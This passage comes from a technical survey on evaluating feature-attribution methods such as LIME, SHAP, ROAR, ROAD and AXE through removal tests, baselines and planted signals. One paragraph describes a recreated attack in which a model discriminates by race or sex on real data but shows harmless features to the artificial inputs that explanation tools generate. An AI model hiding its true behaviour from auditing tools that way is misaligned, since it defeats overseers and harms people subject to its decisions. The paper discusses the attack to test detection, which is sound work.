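| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |
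| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.158 | 0.296 | 0.325 | 0.294 |

Ra-NEM had the best average and came first on every classifier except VGG16, where it came fifth of nine. Information Bottleneck Attribution had the next best average, 0.455, but that covers only the three classifiers other than ViT, on which Ra-NEM averaged 0.490. Training Ra-NEM took 12 to 16 minutes per classifier, after which it ran in 0.004 seconds on average, against 12.8 seconds for RISE.

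On VGG16, RISE scored 0.532, so the best ranking is at least that good and Ra-NEM fell short of it by at least 0.137. Møller and colleagues point out that the trained network predicts a ranking without testing it on the given image, so it sometimes highlights the wrong area.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a similar network trained on the deletion and insertion curves. On 50,000 photographs, the network's rankings scored 0.473 on the difference between the two curves. A method that removes subsets of image patches, without optimising the curves, did better, scoring 0.496. After three further training steps on each photograph, the network scored 0.527, overtaking it.

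Zhou and Shah optimised these curves directly for text in 2022, before Møller and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so. Schinagl and colleagues also cite a method that optimises the curves separately for every image.

### Does a searched ranking only exploit the test?

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. A searched ranking might exploit some detail of the removal test and do badly on anything else. Zhou and Shah therefore tried their rankings on tests that the search had not optimised:

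| Ranking | Sentences where removing the top word flips the class | Share of words removed before the class flips (lower is better) | Rank correlation with single removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched | 25.0% | 25.2% | 0.438 |
| LIME | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Occlusion | 26.4% | 40.6% | 1.000 |
| Gradient | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
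| Random | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

Occlusion scores best on the tests in the first and last columns by construction, because those tests use only single removals. The searched ranking came first on the remaining test and stayed close to the leaders on top-word flips. On a fourth test, a random order beat every method. That test restores words from least to most important and rewards a steady rise in the output. But a good ranking puts words that count against the prediction last, so they are restored first and lower the output before it rises. Zhou and Shah reasonably conclude that the test is flawed.

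All of these tests delete words, so they can't rule out overfitting to deletion. Another experiment could rule this out because it checked the rankings against words that Zhou and Shah had planted. They gave the sentences random labels, inserted or substituted words that matched the labels, and retrained the model so that it had to rely on those words. When they planted a single word, such as "excellent" or "terrible", the searched ranking always put it first, as did LIME and occlusion. When they planted a whole sentence in one class only, the searched ranking placed 92% of the planted words at the top, compared with 84% for LIME. With a planted sentence in both classes, the figure was 67%, compared with 72% for LIME and occlusion. When they swapped small words such as "a" and "the" throughout the text in both classes, it was 60%, compared with 65% for SHAP.

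The searched ranking's clear lead on removal tests therefore nearly disappears here. Zhou and Shah explain that when both classes contain planted words, deleting a sentence's planted words doesn't turn it into an example of the other class, so the output may not fall much. A searched ranking is reliable for the change it was optimised for, but there is no strong reason to expect it to beat LIME on a different question.

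The search could also exploit quirks of the model. Because it tries thousands of sentence fragments, it might rank a word highly only because deleting it from one strange fragment happened to change the classifier's output. LIME and SHAP are protected from this because they average over many fragments. To check, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the ranks, up to a standard deviation of four places. The searched rankings lost comprehensiveness slightly faster than the others but were still the best at the highest noise level. If their lead had depended on a few unusual fragments, this much noise should have eliminated it.

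Hase and colleagues also trained versions of their models on texts with most of the words masked, so that such fragments were no longer unfamiliar. On comprehensiveness, their search still beat LIME on five of six datasets, although its lead shrank on four of those five. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the lead fell from 20.8 points to 11.6. On the sixth dataset, LIME moved slightly ahead. Unfamiliar inputs may therefore explain part of search's advantage, but they don't explain all of it.

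The danger is probably greater for images, where a search over single pixels has far more freedom. Schinagl and colleagues warn that a network trained pixel by pixel could learn to target the classifier's weaknesses. They instead train on larger regions, whose size and position they vary at random, and penalise isolated peaks in the scores.

A deeper objection is that the comparison is circular. Zhou and Shah show that one can turn any definition of importance into a test that it wins. If d(x) is the list of scores a method gives for input x, grade every other list s by

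−‖s − d(x)‖

which is highest, at zero, when s equals d(x). Graded by their distance from LIME's scores, LIME's scores are perfect and the searched ranking fails. Winning a test built from one's own definition is then no evidence that the definition is a good one. Edin and colleagues list this among the standing criticisms of removal tests, which may measure only how similar two attribution methods are.

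The objection defeats the claim that the searched ranking is the correct explanation because it has the highest score, but it weakens the comparison itself much less. The fall in output when certain words are removed is a fact about the model, whatever one thinks of any attribution method, whereas a test based on distance from LIME matters only to someone who already trusts LIME. LIME's ranking achieves an average fall of 0.682 where 0.740 is possible, and this remains true even if the user cares about something else. Zhou and Shah themselves want researchers to judge explanations by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation, because no search can optimise that in advance.

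Searching can also expose a badly chosen objective. De Cao and colleagues describe a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for the smallest set of digits that preserves the answer returns a single 8, although the model counts all of them. De Cao and colleagues blame the search. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its stated objective, and that anyone who dislikes the result should define what it means for a model to use a feature and search for that instead. They are right that the fault lies in the objective, but there is no agreed definition of "use" to replace it.

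A ranking found by search gives the order of the features but not the size of their effects, and a better search would not change that. In the three-feature example, the search returns x1, x2, x3, which Zhou and Shah's method would convert to scores of 3, 2 and 1. These scores suggest that x1 matters more than x2, although the two are interchangeable, and that x3 matters a third as much as x1, which matches none of the effects calculated earlier. Ra-NEM's scores also give only an order. Zhou and Shah defend leaving out sizes partly on the grounds that many popular toolkits show only the top few features by default and that popular tests rarely use sizes either. But an order alone is little help to a lender who wants to know how much a fact about an applicant changed the decision. Gu and colleagues used a test that compares summed scores with the effects of removing random groups of features.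 On CLIP ViT-L/14, the gradient scored 0.188 and greedy search scored 0.174.

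## Does removing a feature reveal its importance or only break the input?

The case against removal tests is that a fall in output may measure damage to the input rather than the importance of the removed features. Removing features creates off-distribution inputs. For example, a photograph with half its pixels blacked out looks like nothing in a classifier's training data. Training does not settle how a model responds to such inputs, so its output can change for reasons that have little to do with the missing features. Sarpong and Commey restate the argument strongly, calling a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

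The best-known evidence comes from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), which replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on intact photographs to 0.5% on the damaged ones. A new classifier trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information had therefore survived, and much of the first classifier's drop in accuracy must have come from the damaged photographs being unlike those it was trained on.

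The three-feature example shows how training can leave a response unsettled. Suppose x1 and x2 always match in the training data, so that both are 0 or both are 1. Three different functions then fit the data equally well:

| Function | Fall when x1 goes | Fall when x1 and x2 go | Fall when x3 goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| ½·(x1 + x2) + 0.4·x3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
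| x1·x2 + 0.4·x3 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |

Removing x1 alone creates the input (0, 1, 1), which never occurs in the data, and the functions give different outputs for it. Which function a network learns may depend on its random starting weights. The other two removals create inputs that do occur, and the functions give the same output for each.

But the user has only one of these models, and its response to (0, 1, 1) is a fact about that model. Hase and colleagues make this argument in reply to Hooker and colleagues. With a single trained model, the cause of a drop in confidence is unambiguous, because only the features changed. For the altered input to be familiar, the model would have needed different training data, which would make it a different model.

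This reply works if "representative" means that the scores match the effect of a stated change, and the user cares about that change. A bank that fills blank income fields with zero needs to know what its model does with a zero, even if the resulting application looks odd. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) similarly argues that a method can deliberately explore unfamiliar inputs, for instance to test robustness, as long as they suit the explanatory task.

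The reply fails if the user takes a score to show what the model learned to treat as evidence, which is how Hase and colleagues think most people read scores. They imagine a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A tester removes a word by replacing it with a mask token, which never appeared in that training. Every word's score then depends on the model's output for the mask token, and that output depends largely on the random seed and the training settings. When the mask token replaces "excellent", the model's output really does fall, but the size of the fall depends partly on the seed.

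### Which baseline?

In a linear model with weights wᵢ, replacing feature i with its baseline bᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ·(xᵢ − bᵢ). If the baseline is black, removing a bright pixel changes the output more than removing a darker pixel with the same weight, and removing a black pixel doesn't change it at all. Hsieh and colleagues designed Robustness-S to avoid this problem.

Picard and colleagues' proof that the best ranking depends on the baseline starts from a formula for linear models. Suppose the baseline is zero and there are d features. A feature removed at step k stays removed for d − k + 1 steps, so it lowers the sum of the outputs along the deletion curve by (d − k + 1)·wᵢ·xᵢ. Early steps have the largest multipliers, so removing features in descending order of wᵢ·xᵢ gives the lowest curve. Gradient times input, occlusion and Integrated Gradients all give that order, as does RISE,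 whose scores on a linear model are ½·wᵢ·xᵢ plus a constant.

Picard and colleagues conclude that when features are removed by adding noise, which changes the output by ½·wᵢ on average, it is optimal to remove the features with the largest gradients first. Their proof has the sign backwards. Raising a feature with a positive weight raises the output, but a lower output is better on the deletion test, so the features with the smallest gradients should go first. Removing the largest gradients first is best only on a test where a higher output is better. Their main conclusion still holds after the correction, because the best order still depends on the baseline.

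The theorem also adds noise to pixels, whereas the experiments replace pixels with noise, which gives an average fall of wᵢ·(xᵢ − ½). Three pixels are enough to make all these orders differ:

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C | Best deletion order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 3 | −0.8 | |
| Value | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Fall when set to black | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | A, B, C |
| Average fall when noise replaces it | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.4 | A, C, B |
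| Average fall when noise is added | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.4 | C, A, B |

Pixel C is black, and brightening it would lower the model's output. It ranks last in importance when the test replaces pixels with black, because the replacement leaves it unchanged, and first when the test adds noise.

Picard and colleagues scored 14,000 explanations of a ResNet50 image classifier using 11 baselines, including black, the average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of attribution methods on deletion changed greatly with the baseline. The ranking on insertion was much steadier, because insertion starts from an image made entirely of the baseline and about 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. They measured this by the distance between the network's internal representation of an image and that of the nearest training image. Most of the deletion score came from early steps,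 when the images were still close to real ones. A good insertion score may therefore mean mainly that a ranking quickly restores an image that resembles the training data. On a vision transformer, even the insertion ranking was less steady. Subtracting the deletion average from the insertion average, as in the tests of Ra-NEM, did not remove the dependence on the baseline.

No baseline in the experiment was satisfactory. For most baselines, the classifier still confidently predicted a class when the image contained nothing else. Baselines that removed more information, measured by how far the class scores shrank, also produced less familiar images.

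They instead make a baseline image for each model. They optimise the image to bring the activations in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that only the last layer's constants determine the class scores. To keep the image natural, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its dataset average and adjust only the phases, which determine where the patterns fall. This baseline removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data.

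The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. The measure of information removed is the size of the class scores, which the optimiser shrinks almost directly, so a better result on that measure does not establish that the baseline picks out more accurate explanations. The images also vary greatly between models, so testing two models this way means changing their inputs in different ways.

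### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues tried to remove the effect of unfamiliarity by retraining. Their method, Remove and Retrain (ROAR), works as follows:

1. Compute attribution scores for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace a fixed share of the top-scored pixels in every image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

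A larger drop in accuracy counts in favour of the scores. Hooker and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data in which only four of 16 features were informative, and deliberately ranked those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly even though the removed features were useless. With retraining, it stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and only the informative ones remained.

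On three large collections of photographs, the gradient and Integrated Gradients did worse than removing pixels at random, while SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. The last two methods compute scores for 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared scores, and VarGrad takes the variance of the scores.

These results were surprising in 2018, but they reflect the data as much as the model. The scores describe the original model, not the retrained one. If x1 and x2 always match, a new model trained without x1 uses x2 instead, and its accuracy doesn't drop, whichever of the three functions the original model had learned. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged both problems. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their benchmark because it measures how informative features are in the data, and they wanted to test scores for a particular model.

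The shape of the missing region matters too. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023; revised version presented in 2026) compared two ways of erasing random parts of bird photographs. With half of each image gone, a retrained classifier was 71% accurate if the erased pixels were scattered and 28% accurate if they formed one rectangle. With 90% gone, the figures were 62% and 5%. The rectangle would therefore score as a much better explanation under ROAR, even though neither kind of erasure depends on the model. Scattered gaps do less harm, probably because much of what is missing can be inferred from neighbouring pixels.

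Song and colleagues also blurred the score maps of several methods before running ROAR. Blurring improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and replacing each score with the largest nearby score improved it in 74. Both operations use only the scores, so by a theorem of information theory they cannot add information about the model.

A small example shows that attribution scores can get a better ROAR result even after losing all information about the model. Let x1 and x2 be independent coin flips, let the label equal x1, and suppose the most important feature is x1 for half of the models and x2 for the rest. With accurate scores, ROAR removes x1 only half the time. If the scores instead rank x1 first for every model, ROAR always removes it and the result is better, even though the scores no longer depend on the model.

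Song and colleagues are right that a better ROAR result need not mean more informative scores, but this doesn't show that blurring made the scores less accurate. Reversing the signs of scores that rank features backwards adds no information either, but it corrects the ranking. The random rectangles are harder to explain away. They also cast doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed more scattered pixels.

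In 2021, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, compared the two ends of a ranking directly:

DiffROAR = accuracy after retraining on only the top k% of pixels − accuracy after retraining on only the bottom k%

A positive value means that the top-ranked pixels are more useful for predicting the class. For ordinary ResNet classifiers on two collections of photographs, the gradient's ranking gave negative values whenever k was below 40%, so its top pixels were less useful than its bottom ones. For simpler networks, the ranking gave positive values on photographs of house numbers but did no better than random on pictures of clothing. When Shah and colleagues trained the networks to withstand adversarial attacks, the gradient's ranking did much better on all four datasets.

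DiffROAR shares ROAR's dependence on retraining, so Shah and colleagues also built images in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 in either the top or bottom half, chosen at random, and a meaningless pattern in the other half. Networks classified the digits with 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern almost never changed a prediction. Yet the gradient highlighted both halves, whereas it highlighted only the digit when the digit was always at the top. Shah and colleagues use the term "feature leakage" when the gradient for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

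They proved that leakage can occur in a very wide network with one hidden layer. The input has d blocks, and the evidence is in one block chosen at random from the first half. One classifier that separates the classes by the widest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large on all d/2 blocks where the evidence could appear and zero on the rest.

The gradient still correctly gives the model's response to a tiny change, even in the meaningless pattern, but it doesn't show where the evidence for this prediction was.

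### Realistic infilling and the shape of the mask

Retraining has another weakness, which is that the model can learn from the position of the removed pixels. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) analysed this problem in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*. Suppose a classifier is trained to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation highlights the object, so the tester blacks it out. A retrained classifier can then use the position of the black patch to get the answer, so its accuracy stays high and the good explanation scores badly.

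Rong and colleagues separate this leak from what the tester wants to measure. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the missing pixels, and x′ the altered image. I(x′; C) is the mutual information between x′ and C, the amount that one reveals about the other. It limits the accuracy a retrained classifier can reach. Then

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The term I(x′; C | M) is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. I(C; M) is the information in the mask's shape. The last term offsets I(C; M), but it is zero if a classifier can work out the mask from the altered image, for example when the missing pixels all have a distinctive colour.

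Rong and colleagues' remedy, Remove and Debias (ROAD), makes the mask hard to detect by filling each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. With ROAD, the ranking of attribution methods depended much less on whether they removed the most or the least important pixels first. Retraining also made little difference, so they dropped it and saved up to 99% of the computation. But two versions of a test can agree and still share a bias. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with ROAD, blurring improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons.

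A generative model can fill gaps more realistically, but it can also restore the evidence that the test was meant to remove. Picard and colleagues consider a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If the tester removes the snow, the generative model paints in more, and if the tester removes the dog, it may paint snow there too, which adds to the evidence. In both cases the classifier's output barely falls, although it depends entirely on snow. Sarpong and Commey still regard realistic infilling as the principled fix, but note that it adds a second model to validate.

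Tables of data raise a similar difficulty. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* found that preserving the correlations between columns of a census dataset made altered rows more typical, but the method still generated many negative values for quantities that can't be negative. For text, Hase and colleagues removed random words in five ways and measured how well ordinary models classified the result. Using a mask token or making the network ignore the word's position worked best. Surprisingly, averaging over a language model's guesses for the missing words often left accuracy more than 10 points below the best method, perhaps because a plausible guess can change a sentence's meaning.

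### Training on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues used masked training to check their search, and they also offer it as a remedy for unfamiliar inputs. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label. This lowered accuracy on intact texts by 0.7 points on average over six datasets. It raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points, and most of the differences between ways of removing words disappeared.

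Unlike ROAR, this method lets a tester examine the model that users will rely on, one prediction at a time. It works only if the developer adopts it from the start, because training on masked copies changes what the model learns. Suppose x1 and x2 always match in the original data. If a masked copy has x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, x1 must be missing, so the model learns to treat both as 1. Training now determines the model's response to (0, 1, 1), but its scores may not describe a model trained without masking.

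Masked training had a large effect on removal tests. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of words and kept the set whose removal most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. For yes-or-no questions about a passage, the best sets scored 55.8 points on comprehensiveness with ordinary training and 31.6 with masked training. They attribute the difference to unfamiliar inputs, which can more easily push a model to extreme confidence. That is probably part of the reason, but a model trained to cope with missing words should also depend less on any particular word, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the whole 24-point difference.

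### Testing on real inputs only

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, avoid altered inputs. They argue that an explanation's grade should not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. Their test, AXE, takes the n top-scored features for an input and finds the k real inputs that are closest on those features alone. It then predicts the model's output from its outputs on those neighbours. AXE's score is the share of inputs for which this prediction is correct.

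Their illustration has two features and four clusters of data, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model predicts class 1 when the first feature is positive and ignores the second. For the input (2, 2), the nearest neighbours on the first feature are nearly all in class 1, so that feature alone is enough to recover the prediction. The nearest neighbours on the second feature are split about evenly between the classes. A test that adds noise to one feature at a time gives both features an importance of zero until the noise is large enough to push the input across the decision boundary, and noise that large makes many of the altered inputs unrealistic.

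AXE has its clearest advantage on models designed to deceive. Rawal and colleagues recreated an attack on LIME and SHAP in which a model discriminates by race or sex on real data but uses harmless features on the artificial inputs these methods generate. They compared correct explanations, which ranked the protected attribute first, with explanations that ranked a harmless decoy first. AXE scored the correct explanation higher in all ten versions of the attack on credit and criminal-justice data. A test that adds noise to the top-ranked feature failed in three versions, and one that adds noise to the bottom-ranked feature failed in seven.

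However, the experiment was an easy test for AXE because the protected attribute recovered at least 95% of the model's predictions, while the decoys recovered 68% to 77%. AXE measures how well a feature predicts the output, which can be high even for a feature the model ignores. If x1 and x2 always match, they have the same neighbours and get the same AXE score, even if the model uses only x1. Observational Shapley values share this property, which helps an auditor looking for stand-ins but can mislead a user deciding which feature to change.

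Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, extend the argument to groups of models that make similar predictions on real data. They want explanations to differ when the models' internal mechanisms differ, and to match when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. AXE can't always do both, because it uses only the models' outputs on real data. The three functions that agree whenever x1 equals x2 get identical AXE scores, although one depends on both features and another on only one. The paper's claim that AXE can determine when a model uses a protected attribute is too strong for the same reason, since a model that used a perfect stand-in for race would give the same results. To find out what happens when x1 changes and x2 does not, a tester has to run the model on (0, 1, 1), even if that input is unfamiliar.

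## Do the scores find features that a model is known to use?

Running a model on an altered input shows only the effect of a change that someone thought to make. Developers who inspect scores for artefacts are usually looking for ones they don't already suspect. If they suspected that the model relied on a hospital's watermark, they could run it on the same X-rays with and without the watermark and compare the outputs. For artefacts they don't suspect, they have no known correct answer against which to check the scores.

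To know in advance which feature a model uses, researchers plant one in the data and train a model that has to use it. They then check whether that feature gets high attribution scores.

### A signal the model has to use

Adding a watermark to the training images is not enough, because the model may ignore it and use the original features instead. Zhou and colleagues first make the original features nearly useless. With two classes, their construction works as follows:

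1. Reassign the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A model that uses only the original features then has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). At r = 0.5 the labels are coin flips, so the ceiling is 50%.
2. Plant a signal that depends on the new label, for example by adding a watermark to every image in the positive class and leaving the negative class alone.
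3. Mark the region that contains every pixel the signal could have changed. The region is the same for both classes, since a model can treat a missing watermark as evidence for the negative class.
4. Train a model and measure its accuracy on new images. If the accuracy is well above the ceiling, the model must be using the signal.

With 200 test images and labels assigned by coin flip, a model that did not use the signal would have less than one chance in 10⁴³ of reaching 95% accuracy, so luck is not a realistic explanation.

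Zhou and colleagues then compute the region's share of the scores:

share = Σ |sᵢ| over the region / Σ |sᵢ| over the whole image

Researchers trained 100 classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with labels assigned by coin flip. To make the labels predictable, they gave each pair one of five signals: a watermark, a stripe of noise, a stripe of shifted colour, a dimmed centre or blurred edges. For the 70% of classifiers that were more than 95% accurate, they expected close to 100% of the total attribution to fall in the region containing the signal. None of the five attribution methods they tried came close consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, which is about halfway between the 40% expected from random scores and a perfect 100%.

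The scores often marked a watermark when it was present but missed the same region when the model used the watermark's absence as evidence. SHAP also gave a larger share of the attribution to watermarks with bigger text, although the models relied on small text just as much. This makes SHAP less useful for finding artefacts, because people can find the conspicuous ones without help.

Zhou and colleagues tested text models in the same way. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The first model they tested used attention, a mechanism that combines information from different words using weights that add up to 1. Researchers sometimes read these weights as attribution scores. The model was more than 97% accurate, so it had to use the articles, but they received only 8.6% of the attention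 while making up 7.9% of the words. In a harder version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label. Over 11 training runs, those articles received 15.9% of the attention on average, but their share varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. The model was a small recurrent network, so the results may not hold for larger language models.

Rationale models did better. They have a selector that picks some of the words and a classifier that receives only those words. When all the articles matched the label, nearly all of these models picked the articles almost perfectly. When half of the articles were useless for predicting the label, the models still picked articles almost exclusively, but some picked useless ones instead of useful ones. Although the classifier cannot use an unselected word, it may ignore some of the selected ones.

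### How much credit should the signal get?

A share of 100% is a reasonable target for the features that determine the class, but it may be wrong for the size of the output. Suppose a model computes 5w + u, where w is +1 or −1 depending on the watermark and u is between −4 and 4 depending on the bird. It predicts the positive class when the total is above zero. The watermark determines every prediction, so the model is perfectly accurate. But when w = 1 and u = 4, the watermark contributes 5 of the 9 units, so its correct share is 56%.

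A model trained on random labels is unlikely to respond to the bird this strongly, but high accuracy doesn't rule this out. The share also adds up absolute values, so small positive and negative scores scattered over the bird count against a method even if they cancel out. Some of the 31% that SHAP assigned outside the known feature may therefore be accurate. The near-random attention weights are harder to justify because the articles were the only useful words.

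When r is above 0.5, the original features are partly informative and the right share is less obvious. Zhou and colleagues calculate a lower limit from Shapley values, with the region and the rest of the image as the two players and accuracy as the payoff. Let p be the model's accuracy. If the region arrives first, accuracy rises from 0.5 to p. If it arrives second, accuracy rises from at most r to p. Averaging the two rises and dividing by the total rise, p − 0.5, gives

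region's share ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect classifier this is 1.5 − r, so at r = 0.7 the region should get at least 80%. SHAP's share for the watermark fell as r rose, as expected, but the other signals showed no such trend, even with SHAP.

Zhou and colleagues find this concerning, but the limit describes the data more than the model. At r = 1, both the bird and the watermark identify the class perfectly, and the formula gives the watermark at least half of the credit even if the model ignores it. It does so because it counts everything one can infer from the watermark as part of the watermark "alone", as observational Shapley values do. Scores outside the limit could therefore still describe the model correctly.

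Even the sign of a planted feature's effect can be ambiguous. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a feature can raise a class's raw score while lowering its probability. Suppose three classes have equal raw scores, and a feature adds 1 to the first, 2 to the second and nothing to the third. The first class's probability falls from 33% to 24% because the second class's raw score rises more. The feature's attribution for the first class should then be positive if it explains the raw score and negative if it explains the probability.

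### Functions with known contributions

Another option is to choose a function whose contributions are easy to calculate and train a network to imitate it. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, simulated a million maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. They defined a regional climate variable as

Y = C1(x1) + C2(x2) + … + C458(x458)

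where each Cᵢ is a function made of straight segments, with Cᵢ(0) = 0. Relative to a baseline of zero, the contribution of point i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). A network with six hidden layers learned to explain slightly more than 99% of the variance in Y.

Across 100,000 test maps, the scores from gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and occlusion had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions. For the gradient, the correlation was close to zero. This doesn't show that the gradient is a poor measure of sensitivity, because the test compared scores only with contributions.

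Occlusion's correlation of about 0.8 falls short of 1 because the network doesn't compute the function perfectly. Setting one feature to zero in this function removes exactly that feature's term, and occlusion measures the network's response to each removal without error, so a perfect network would give a correlation of 1. Nearby sea temperatures rise and fall together, so the network can probably shift weight from one point to its neighbour and still predict Y well. A linear regression on the same data shows the same effect. Gradient times input gives the regression's contributions exactly, but their correlation with the answer key was only about 0.55, because the regression explained just 65% of the variance. The benchmark can identify a method that measures something else, but it can't distinguish between good methods whose correlations are all near 0.8.

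The network that classified circles and squares, which Mamalakis and colleagues used to study shifted inputs, also had an answer key. It had to decide whether the circular or the square frames in an image covered more pixels, and it was right more than 99% of the time. For the circle class, each pixel of a circle should count in favour and each pixel of a square against. In the examples they discuss, the correlations with this key were:

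| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, positive signals only | 0.1–0.2 |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, a fast version of SHAP | 0.5–0.6 |
| Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, two rules combined | 0.8–0.9 |

The method in the first row failed because it gave all the frames the same sign, although some were evidence against the predicted class. The combined version's lead is harder to interpret. The answer key weights every pixel in a frame equally, but a network could estimate area mostly from corners or edges. A method that produces smooth maps will match this smooth key whether or not the network's responses are smooth.

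### The same images with different labels

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) tests whether pixels get higher scores in a model that needs them more, without setting a correct size for any score. Its benchmark, BAM, has 100,000 images made by pasting an object, such as a dog or a backpack, into a scene, such as a bedroom or a bamboo forest. Every object appears in every type of scene. One model learned to name the object, and another learned to name the scene from the same images.

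| Test images | Accuracy of object model | Accuracy of scene model |
|---|---|---|
| Object in scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

With ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time, so each model depends on its own part of the image and does slightly better without the other part. The object's pixels should therefore score higher in the object model. Of the methods that score pixels, GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from the gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, showed the largest difference between the two models. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it is passed back through the network, tended to give similar scores in both.

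Yang and Kim also gradually varied the importance of one object. When a dog appeared only in bamboo forests, a scene model recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% of those without it. When the dog appeared in all ten types of scene, the figures were 95% and 93%. GradCAM's scores for the dog fell roughly in step with its importance, while the scores from the other pixel-based methods changed much less.

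Another test in the benchmark is less convincing. Yang and Kim searched for dog-like patches that barely changed the model's output, and counted it as an error if adding the patch changed the region's average score by more than 10%. Most methods other than GradCAM and the gradient gave the patch much higher scores in over 80% of images. But an unchanged output doesn't prove that a new feature is unimportant. In the three-feature example, going from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1, 1) leaves the output at 1.4, while the Shapley value of x2 rises from 0 to 0.5. The test would count this rise as an error, even though it is correct because x2 can now replace x1.

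### Spurious signals

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted a shortcut by placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The model classified the empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so they treated an explanation that marked only the background as correct. They compared each method's scores with this explanation using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the 15 methods, and below 0.08 for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. It was at least 0.78 for all the methods against a second reference explanation, but that reference was weighted by each method's own scores for the empty background, so the comparison is partly between a method and itself.

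Zhou and colleagues found a more basic problem: a model trained on these images was also highly accurate on the animals alone. Accuracy on the background shows that the background is enough to predict the label, but not that the animal has no effect. When both predict the label, a model could use either or both, and accuracy can't show which. Reassigning the labels at random solves this problem because the animal then no longer predicts the label.

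In the same experiments, Adebayo and colleagues compared the scores for an image when the model had trained on it with the right label and with the wrong one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the scores are unlikely to help anyone find mislabelled training examples.

Developers who use scores don't know which signal to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied that situation with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background of images from one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images from other classes and counted how many the model then assigned to the class with the planted signal. They classed a model as spurious if more than 85%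 of the images switched and as normal if fewer than 10% did. This test is better evidence of reliance than accuracy is, because it directly measures the model's response to the signal.

The next table shows how closely the scores for images with a tag match an answer key that marks only the tag. A useful method should show high similarity for the spurious model and low similarity for the normal model.

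| Method | Hands, spurious | Hands, normal | Dogs, spurious | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

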